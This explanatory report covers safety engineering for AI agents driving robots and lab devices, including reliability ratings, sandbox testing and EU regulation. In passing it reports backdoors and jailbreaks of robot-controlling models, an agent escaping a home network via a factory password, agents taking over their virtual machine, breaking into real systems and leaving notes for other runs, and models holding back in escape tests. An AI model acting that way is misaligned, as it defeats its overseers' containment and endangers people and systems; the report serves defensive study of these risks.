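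Limits close to the motors therefore catch the most changes, but they work with the least information. A motor controller reads the joint's angle but has no data on whether the beaker contains water or acid. The harness can have that data, so a laboratory needs checks both in the harness and close to the motors.

Someone can also tamper with the model itself. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how computer scientists planted a backdoor in a model, a hidden fault that a secret code word activates. Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because the model itself sends the harmful command. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) explains that the researchers also built PROTEA, a defence that checks for unsafe plans before the robot carries them out.

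A model might notice from the results that its commands are changing on the way to the robot. Berman and colleagues simulated a task in which a robot dog's movements drifted further and further from what the model had ordered. Models generally did better with a view from behind the robot than with the robot's own camera. A fixed camera in the laboratory could also provide an outside view, preferably without sending its pictures through the robot's computer.

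### When the connection drops

Connections to a model fail for ordinary reasons, such as cloud outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a Microsoft outage in November that affected both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A timer could stop the arm when messages stop arriving, as in Spot's software emergency stop, but the model is too slow to supply those messages. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a model without extended reasoning usually took 5 to 15 seconds to reply when given one or two images. A timer would have to allow at least 15 seconds, and an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. A better design has the harness send a signal several times a second and stops the arm after half a second without one. The arm then travels 10 cm before it starts to brake.

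The harness may keep sending that signal after it has lost its connection to the model, so every command also has to end by itself. For example, the model should send "raise the gripper 20 cm" rather than "keep raising the gripper". When the connection returns, delayed commands may arrive all at once, so the robot's computer should reject any with an old timestamp.

Stopping is not always safe either, especially when many machines stop together. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*). EVMagz reports that customer service staff blamed the network, while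 industry insiders thought a built-in safety response had stopped the cars. Both explanations could be right, since a lost connection may have triggered the safety response. Baidu had not announced a cause at that point.

Waymo had a similar problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled the traffic lights. Its cars could handle dead traffic lights without help, but they sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation first. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) explains that many cars asked at once while the mobile network was also down. The cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles, and the city's emergency management director complained that responders had to move the cars.

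Waymo's backup failed at the same time as what it was meant to back up. A laboratory can look for such dependencies by cutting one connection at a time while the arm moves slowly and nobody is within its reach. It should then switch off everything that shares a power supply or a router together, because real outages rarely affect only one cable.

### A machine that nobody meant to connect

In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, says an agent escaped its developers there as early as 2019. Antani says a co-founder was running a prototype on a home network when the agent found the control page of a networked sound card and logged in with the factory password. A misconfigured firewall then let the agent out of the home network, and it began scanning other systems.

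This is a recollection from seven years later, by someone whose company sells security testing, but all of it is plausible. A sound card is about as harmless as a networked device can be, but logging into a heater with a factory password would have taken the agent no more skill and no expertise in robotics. Some older industrial equipment has no password and accepts commands from any computer on its network.

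A speed limit or fence would not have helped here, because the boundaries that failed were a password and a firewall. Before a test, someone should therefore scan the network from the agent's position and account for every device that responds, including easily overlooked ones such as cameras, door locks and thermostats. Antani and Evan Peña, of the security startup Armadin, advise treating agents like insider threats, with limited permissions and a log of everything they do on the network. The comparison seems right because the agent already has access to the network when the test begins.

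### Robots that open a way into the network

An intruder can also take control of a robot through its network connection. In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in the software of its robot arms with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An intruder who could reach one service on the controller over the network could take over the controller without logging in. The company has fixed the flaw and notes that the service had to be switched on for the attack to work, and that its arms are not meant to be reachable from the internet.

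Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, was less reassured. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she describes the control box as a general-purpose Linux computer, often on a network with few internal barriers. An intruder could take control of one arm, with some danger to people nearby, or move on to a whole fleet and the equipment around it.

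Flaws like this can also disable the robot's protections. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, took over a Unitree G1 humanoid by radio from close range. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an intruder could use that access to switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), and to attack other G1s in range. Laflamme tested the spread between robots on only two of them, in one room. Unitree repaired its cloud service before Laflamme published the findings and has since released new robot software that reportedly blocks the attack. Testers therefore can't rely on collision detection if the computer it runs on is insecure.

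Remote stops have the same weakness. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop, and an intruder could lock the operator out. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix. Testers should not count a stop command sent over Wi-Fi as an emergency stop if an intruder on the same network can block it.

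A robot's own network connection can also give a sandboxed agent access to the internet. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also ran an AI agent on the robot and had it prepare an attack on other systems. If a laboratory blocks all internet access from its agent's sandbox but then connects the sandbox to such a robot, the agent might gain outbound access through the robot. Firewall rules therefore have to cover the robot's own connections, and testers should disable any mobile or Bluetooth radio that bypasses the firewall.

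On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., intruders could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws specific to robots over a network, without a login or any mistake by the user. Only about half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Researchers choose which robots to examine, so these figures do not measure the share of all robots that are vulnerable, but they do suggest that a laboratory cannot rely on updates alone.

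AI systems now find such flaws themselves. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which shares its main title with the earlier paper by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, lists 38 flaws that an AI tool identified in three consumer robots, including a lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton. It rates 16 as critical, although some were identified by reading code and have no working attack. An agent that can do this might find flaws in the robot it controls, so testers should install updates and set up a separate network before they connect the agent.

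Sometimes the weak point is the manufacturer's cloud service, which a laboratory's firewall does not protect. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that one researcher could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active robot the company had sold. A laboratory could disconnect its robots from the manufacturer, but they may then be harder to shut down. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, point out that permanent connections to a fleet are a security risk, but that without them, shutting down a fleet may mean visiting many buildings.

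### The cybersecurity rules in ISO 10218

According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". A flaw that let someone switch off a speed limit would clearly be covered, but one that only leaked video from the robot's camera might not be.

In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the committee that wrote ISO 10218 explains that the revised standard makes a cybersecurity risk assessment compulsory. For guidance, the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, which relies on IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443 itself. The committee is also preparing a further document, ISO 20218-3, because ISO 10218's coverage of cybersecurity is limited.

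The new edition also covers safety messages sent over a network, which the old one did not mention. It mostly uses the black channel approach, in which engineers assume that the network may lose, delay or damage any message and put the checks in the devices at each end. A typical safety message carries a sequence number and a check code, and must arrive within a set time. If it is late or damaged, the receiving device goes to its safe state. The requirements differ between the network inside the robot, which links the controller to the joints, and the one that links the robot to the rest of the cell.

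Ordinary check codes detect accidental errors in messages, but an intruder who knows how to calculate the code can attach a correct one to a false message. The black channel therefore does not replace the cybersecurity assessment.

IDEC lists another clause, on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control". It is meant to ensure that a robot accepts commands from only one source at a time. When a technician picks up the teach pendant, nobody elsewhere should be able to start the arm. This rule suits language models well, because it would lock out an agent in a data centre just as it would a colleague in the next room.

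However, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard that covers the robot itself, treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever builds the cell still has to assess the finished application. That assessment would normally cover outsiders trying to gain access. If a language model drives the robot, engineers should also treat the model as a possible intruder, even though its access is authorized.

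### Why refusals do not make movements safe

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes how Fazl Barez and colleagues got robots run by language models to accept harmful instructions. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had earlier done the same with two robots and a driving simulator, according to *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* (Choi).

Better refusals would help with requests like those, but they would not determine whether a movement is safe. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. No angle of the kettle is dangerous in itself, because the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Instructions for building a bomb, by contrast, are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a developer can collect examples and train a model to refuse.

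The wording of the request may also give the model no reason to refuse. "Pour the water" is harmless as text, and the only sign of danger is the hand in the camera image. Alt and colleagues note that safety training on text carries over poorly to models that also take in images, and that current safety methods are not well suited to judging motor commands. The model is also slow, so the child may arrive while it is still processing an older image.

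Barez wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a zone around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Both would prevent many injuries, but a zone that keeps the arm away from a child does not stop hot water from running off the table towards the child. Alt and colleagues make the broader point that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

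### Any connected machine

Connecting an AI system to a robot has so far usually taken slow, deliberate engineering. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Isola (2026) argues that this may soon change. Language models already use calculators, search engines and whole computers as tools, and Isola expects them to use robots in the same way.

Most robot intelligence today runs on the robot, and engineers adapt it to each type of machine. A general model runs in the cloud and needs no such adaptation, so the robot may need no new sensors, motors or processors, only a software update that gives the model access to its sensor readings and controls. The model might then operate a car as easily as a factory arm. Isola's main claim is that AI control could spread quickly to existing machines. Language models are still far worse at controlling robots than systems built for the job.

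Isola also points out that slow thinking and limited internet speeds delay each command, and that a model in the cloud may be less dependable than a proven robot controller, which matters most where safety is at stake. Isola suspects that engineers will overcome these limits. Isola adds in a footnote that users would presumably have to give a model permission to control a machine, but that hackers might bypass this requirement.

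There is already fairly good evidence that AI models can connect to robots easily, since Ilie and colleagues' model connected to a robot dog with little human help. The evidence that they can control robots well is weaker. In July 2026, none of the models that Berman and colleagues tried could guide a real robot dog once around an office. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. Alt and colleagues also doubt that language models will simply "solve" robotics, because different physical tasks need different abilities and robot models still need adapting to each body. For containment, though, connection matters more than skill, because even a clumsy agent can start a fire if it has access to a heater.

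If Isola is right, engineers will have trouble with their safety cases. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a factory arm, much of that evidence comes from measurements of one fixed program.

A general model has no fixed program, and the developer may update it in the cloud, so the robot's behaviour can change without anyone touching the robot. Testers can ask for a fixed version of the model and treat each new version as a new program. Even then, the machines still have no safety case for AI control, because nobody expected an AI system to operate them.

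A safety case based on worst-case measurements and enforced limits would last longer, because it would still hold with a new model as long as that model could not change the limits. But it covers one machine at a time, and a general model can run several.

### One agent, three machines

In a laboratory, one agent might run a robotic arm, a heater and a liquid handler, which measures and dispenses liquids. Similar set-ups already exist. According to Anthropic, Genentech's protein test used a liquid handler, an arm and a plate reader.

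The laboratory's network rule lets the harness reach the model and the three machines, and blocks all other traffic to or from them. The device limits keep the arm over its own bench and below 0.25 metres per second, hold the heater at or below 60 °C, and restrict the liquid handler to 10 millilitres per transfer. The agent cannot change any of these settings.

| Event | Network rule | Device limits |
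|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send data to an outside server | Stops it | No effect |
| The agent tries to log into a freezer in the next room | Stops it | No effect |
| An intruder on the office network sends commands to the arm | Stops them | Stop only those beyond the arm's limits |
| The agent sets the heater to 95 °C | No effect | Stop it |
| The agent swings the arm towards someone away from the bench | No effect | Stop it |
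| The agent dispenses acetone, moves it to the heater and warms it to 60 °C | No effect | No effect |
| The agent switches on the heater and then loses its connection | No effect | No effect |

A device driver under the Model Hardware Standard could enforce the heater's limit. The laboratory would have to set up the network rule itself, since Anthropic's announcement, according to eSecurity Planet, gives no details of network isolation, authentication or audit logs. The standard also lets agents discover devices across a network, which makes a laboratory easier to set up, but on a poorly separated network an agent might also discover the neighbours' equipment.

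Every step in the acetone case is within its limit. Acetone boils at 56 °C, and 10 millilitres produce a little over 3 litres of vapour, enough to make about 130 litres of air flammable. A spark from a switch could then ignite the mixture. A model that would refuse to start a fire might still send these three commands, which could be many minutes apart and look like ordinary laboratory work.

One remedy is a program outside the agent's control that records what the liquid handler puts into each beaker and where the arm takes it. The heater would then stay off for any beaker recorded as holding a flammable liquid. Berman and colleagues ask for something similar, a way to let a system affect certain objects but not others. But the record becomes wrong as soon as the arm picks up the wrong beaker or a visitor moves one by hand. A vapour detector that cuts the heater's power does not depend on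 the record. It works like a light curtain, although it protects only against vapours that it can detect. Working under an extractor hood would also help.

The lost connection is easier to deal with. Suppose the agent is heating a beaker of water for ten minutes, and the network fails after five. The heater stays at a permitted 60 °C all night and the beaker dries out. A timer on the heater would prevent this by switching it off unless the harness renews the command. When the connection drops, the arm can usually hold still, but the liquid handler should probably finish the transfer it has started.

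These remedies work only for combinations someone has anticipated. For the rest, a chemist can review the whole procedure before the run, as long as the agent has to stop and ask for another review whenever it changes the plan.

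## Evidence that containment works: reliability ratings, sandbox tests and legal requirements

Any safeguard, such as a light curtain or a heater timer, can fail. Engineers rate the safety functions of machines by how often they are likely to fail, and European law relies on standards that use those ratings. Sandboxes have no comparable rating, largely because the main threat to them is an agent looking for faults, rather than wear, which is the main threat to a relay.

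### Rating a safety function

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). The level depends mainly on the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. For example, a light curtain that can no longer stop a robot arm has failed dangerously, even if nobody has walked through it yet, whereas stopping the arm for no reason is a safe failure. *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the range of failure rates for each level.

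| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

At the worse end of level d, a function fails once in a million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running at 8,760 hours a year. At the better end, it fails once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. No robot runs that long, but a factory group with 1,000 robots running day and night should expect between one and nine such failures a year. Over the 20-year working life that the standard normally assumes, a single function at level d has a 1.7 to 16% chance of failing dangerously.

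Engineers choose a level by considering how serious an injury could be, how often people come near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. Lundteigen's example is a circular saw behind a door that users regularly open to clear out shavings. The blade could kill someone, but users can see it and have room to step back, so engineers would choose level d.

Suppose one switch detects the open door and one contactor, a heavy-duty relay, cuts the motor's power. For parts that wear out with use, manufacturers state B_10D, the number of operations by which 10% of them have failed dangerously. With n operations a year, the mean time to a dangerous failure in years is

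MTTF_D = B_10D / (0.1 × n)

If someone opens the door every minute for 16 hours a day, n is 350,400 openings a year. The switch, with a B_10D of 20 million, lasts 571 years on average, and the contactor, with a B_10D of 2 million, lasts 57 years. The function stops working if either part fails, so their failure rates add up to one failure in 52 years, or 2.2 per million hours, which is only level c.

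If someone opens the door once a day, the same calculation gives almost 50,000 years, but engineers may not use that figure. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard caps the value at 100 years for most designs, so that good components cannot make up for a weak structure. A hundred years is equivalent to 1.14 failures per million hours, which just misses level d, so engineers have to add self-checking or redundancy to reach it.

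With self-checking, separate test equipment regularly confirms that the function still works and normally stops the machine if it doesn't. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous failures in time, the 2.2 failures per million hours fall to about 0.22, which is within level d. The standard generally calls for at least 100 tests for each time someone needs the function, or a test that runs when the function is needed and can stop the machine before it hurts anyone.

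A redundant system has a second channel that does the same job, so if one channel fails, the other still works. Suppose two channels each have 2.2 dangerous failures per million hours, and a daily test finds any failure. Both would fail on the same day from unrelated causes about once in a million years. But if 2% of failures affect both channels at once, the pair fails about once in 2,600 years. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, such as a voltage surge that disables two controllers on the same power supply.

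### What changed for robots in 2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required level d for a robot's safety functions and a structure that keeps working after any single fault. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition also accepts level d without that structure if the function fails dangerously fewer than 4.43 times in ten million hours, or less than once in about 258 years of operation. A manufacturer can therefore use a single channel with good self-checking.

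The new edition also divides robots into two classes, one of its main changes (ISO, 2025). In a Class I robot, the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, move no faster than 250 mm per second and press with no more than 50 newtons. The safety functions of these robots need only reach level b. All other robots are in Class II and must meet the stricter requirement.

A robot counts as Class I only if its hardware cannot exceed those limits even with every software limit removed. A Class I arm would suit a first trial of a language model, because no command could make it press harder than 50 newtons, which is below all the force limits for clamping in DGUV's table. But it could still hold a knife. Level b may also be too low for the finished application. If a stop depends on a level b function in the robot and a level c function in the gripper, the whole chain normally reaches level b at most. The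 company that builds the cell may then have to add a safety function outside the robot.

For finished applications, ISO 10218-2 now suggests a reliability level for each safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d for protective stops, enabling switches and reduced speed, but only level c for the emergency stop. Engineers can choose other levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The lower level makes sense in a factory, where the emergency stop is a backup. When a language model controls the robot, a person may be the only safeguard that notices the robot pouring the wrong liquid, so testers have a good reason to choose level d for the emergency stop too.

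### Random faults and deliberate search

All these calculations assume that faults occur at random and at a constant rate. This is reasonable for most electronic parts during their working life, although iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3* notes that engineers have to check whether it fits their system. The assumption does not fit a capable software agent, because its chance of getting through a barrier depends on whether the barrier has a flaw, how well the agent searches for one and how long it has.

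Hauke and colleagues explain that engineers need not consider two faults with different causes occurring at the same time, because this is so unlikely. But an agent can produce such a combination on purpose, as one of OpenAI's agents did when it took over its virtual machine and then exploited the package service.

Machine standards also cover systematic faults, which are not random. They are mistakes in specification, design or maintenance, and they remain until someone corrects them. Two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, so running both adds little protection. ISO 13849-1 lists measures against systematic faults but gives no way to calculate how often they will cause a failure. Hauke and colleagues warn that without the basics, even the best failure figures "are of no benefit".

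A security flaw in a sandbox is a systematic fault. It is present from the first day, identical in every copy, and harmless until a program triggers it. Nobody can calculate its failures per hour as Lundteigen does for a contactor.

A robot's rating therefore applies only while the agent cannot reach the safety controller. Even then, the agent can affect the rating by triggering a safety function far more often than engineers expected. In the saw example, increasing the rate from one operation a day to one a minute cut the calculated life from almost 50,000 years to 52. Testers can deal with this by counting the stops and ending the run if there are unusually many.

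### A small chance, repeated

Software tests often run hundreds or thousands of times. If each run has a probability p of a serious breach, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of a breach in a single run, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one breach is 1% over ten runs and 63% over a thousand. A short pilot will therefore probably show no breach. To keep the total chance below 1% over 1,000 runs, p must be about 0.001%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to complete roughly 300,000 runs without a breach. By comparison, a safety function at level d has a 0.1 to 1% chance of failing dangerously during 1,000 runs of ten hours each.

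In its first search, Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which models broke into real systems, or about 0.004%. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in is 4% in 1,000 runs and almost 99% in 100,000. The rate is only a rough guide because it combines many different tests. It is also of little use for judging a well-built sandbox, because the network in those runs was open.

The runs are not really independent either, because any flaw in the sandbox is present in every run. 1,000 runs are as safe as one only if the model can't find such a flaw. Otherwise, one success may lead to many more. OpenAI's agents left notes that helped agents in other runs, so the chance of a breach rose as testing went on.

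### Checking a sandbox

The simplest check is whether the sandbox is configured as the testers believe. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address and look for credentials that should not be there. If it reaches the address or finds any such credentials, the run does not start. This check resembles the self-test of a safety function and takes almost no effort.

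A script finds only the mistakes its writers thought of. Supervised escape attempts can find others, and Anthropic asks outside testers to run them, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation begins, because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a standard set of tests of models' ability to escape, and reports that advanced models often got out when the sandbox had common configuration mistakes.

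An escape in such a test proves that the sandbox has a flaw, which the testers can fix. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the model may have run out of time or recognised the test and held back. The outer sandbox also needs to differ from the inner one. If both use the same software, one flaw may let the model escape both, just as one voltage surge can disable two identical controllers.

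Testers have to repeat the checks after any change, such as a software update or a new address on the approved list. A new model also counts as a change, even if the sandbox is unchanged, because it may find a flaw that earlier models missed. The result of an escape test may be out of date in a few months, whereas an engineer can normally rely on a safety function's rating for 20 years.

The rule of 100 tests for every use does not carry over to sandboxes, because an agent may try its barriers thousands of times in an hour. The standard's alternative, a check whenever the safeguard is needed, is more practical. When the firewall blocks a connection, a separate program can check that nothing got through and pause the run if it can't confirm this.

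### Injuries and incident reports

Ratings and tests are predictions, which can be compared with actual accidents. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot". *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the reports employers must file with OSHA when a worker loses a limb or an eye or is hospitalized.

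Both counts are probably too low. A keyword search misses any report that uses "machine" instead of "robot", and the OSHA reports omit minor injuries and many accidents in states with their own safety programmes. Neither study measures how many hours people spent near robots, so nobody can turn the counts into a failure rate to compare with level d. Nearly all of these robots presumably ran fixed programs, so the records are very weak evidence about language models.

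Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of injuries rising after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots, but they give no figures. A rise could come from a faster pace of work as well as from collisions, and these causes would need different remedies.

The records for software agents are better in one respect, because developers keep transcripts. They can count the runs as well as the incidents, and they can replay an incident to find its cause. But the public learns of incidents largely when developers choose to search their transcripts and publish what they find. Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than either. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, which should make its account more reliable but cannot reveal incidents that other companies have not looked for or published.

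The low number of published AI incidents is weaker evidence of safety than a low number of robot deaths, because an intrusion by a software agent can go unnoticed for months, while an employer can hardly overlook a crushed hand. Counting near misses would help a great deal for both. If laboratories published how often a scanner stopped an arm near a person, or a firewall blocked an agent, outsiders could see how often people needed the safeguards and how often they worked.

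### Which rules reach a robot driven by a language model

ISO 10218 applies to a factory arm whether a fixed program or a language model drives it. But the scope of part 1 excludes household, medical, military and police robots, and any robot the public can approach (ISO, 2025). It also excludes some factory hazards, including explosive atmospheres, the movement of a mobile base, and loads such as acids and molten metal. The standard is written for sites where everyone with access is a working adult, so it is doubtful whether it applies to a teaching laboratory. Balancing robots are left to a forthcoming standard, ISO 25785-1.

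The standard is voluntary, but since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow it can presume that their robots meet the EU legal requirements it covers. This presumption comes from the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

| EU rule | What it reaches | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold or put into use in the EU, including those with AI-based safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
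| AI requirements to be added to that Regulation | High-risk AI systems in machinery | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Uses such as recruitment, education and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, rules for AI in other regulated products | High-risk AI in products that remain in Section A of its Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

TNW reports that the Machinery Regulation covers AI-based safety functions for the first time, and that manufacturers in high-risk categories can no longer declare compliance themselves but must have an independent body assess the system. This requirement applies to machine learning that itself performs a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people and stops a robot arm. The Regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour", and lawyers may disagree about whether that includes a network that no longer changes after training.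 A language model that only plans the arm's movements, while an ordinary safety controller does the stopping, should fall outside the requirement, although the rest of the Regulation still applies to the machine.

A Model Hardware Standard file limits a robot's speed and angles, so TNW suggests that it may be a regulated safety component. That seems only partly right, because a fixed limit does not become an AI-based safety function when an AI model reads it. But a company that sold the file as protection for people might well have to prove that it works.

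A laboratory may also have legal duties. Lundteigen explains that under the old Directive, a user who modifies a machine, or combines machines from several makers, can take on the legal role of the manufacturer. A laboratory that connects a language model to a robot arm should check whether it has taken on that role under the new Regulation. The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. This exemption might cover a one-off test rig, but probably not a standard factory arm bought for an experiment.

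The AI Act now has less direct effect on robots than first planned. In July 2026, the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where only certain provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation in time for August 2028. The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component", according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For other products and uses, it postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

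The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months without its detailed AI requirements. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of these, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

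Many tests will fall outside the AI Act because it exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A trial in a closed laboratory would probably be exempt, but one in an occupied office might not be.

### Should anyone certify the model?

These rules favour certifying a fixed safety layer and leaving the language model without a rating. The layer would contain the speed and force limits, the protective stops and the separate controller that enforces them. Engineers can calculate how often its parts fail, and the results stay valid when the developer updates the model.

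It makes sense to leave the model unrated, because establishing a comparable figure for it by testing would be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that the model causes fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, testers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot 342 years, or 1,000 robots about four months, and the testing would have to start again with each new version of the model.

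The objection is that a fixed layer cannot recognise many of the ways a robot can hurt someone. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it does not predict that the glass will fall and break. The robot moves slowly, presses gently and touches nobody, so its safety layer could work perfectly at level d and still not prevent the accident. A customer may assume that the robot's certificate covers such accidents. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI systems, and argue that current rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous, continually learning robots.

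Testing the model's judgement would help with these hazards, but the score could not replace a performance level. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of household tasks safely and performs ten tasks an hour. It makes one unsafe choice every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. Even if only one unsafe choice in 100 could injure someone, the rate would be 100 times too high. The tests are still worth running and publishing because they cover hazards that the fixed layer misses and would show whether an update had made the model worse.

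Certifying only the fixed layer is the better rule for factories and laboratories, provided the certificate lists the hazards that the layer does not detect. Engineers can then address many of those hazards by adding a simple device, such as a vapour detector, or by keeping the dangerous object out of the robot's reach. In a home, people bring in new objects every day and leave them where they like, so nobody could complete the list. People would need much stronger evidence about the model's judgement before leaving a household robot alone with a child.
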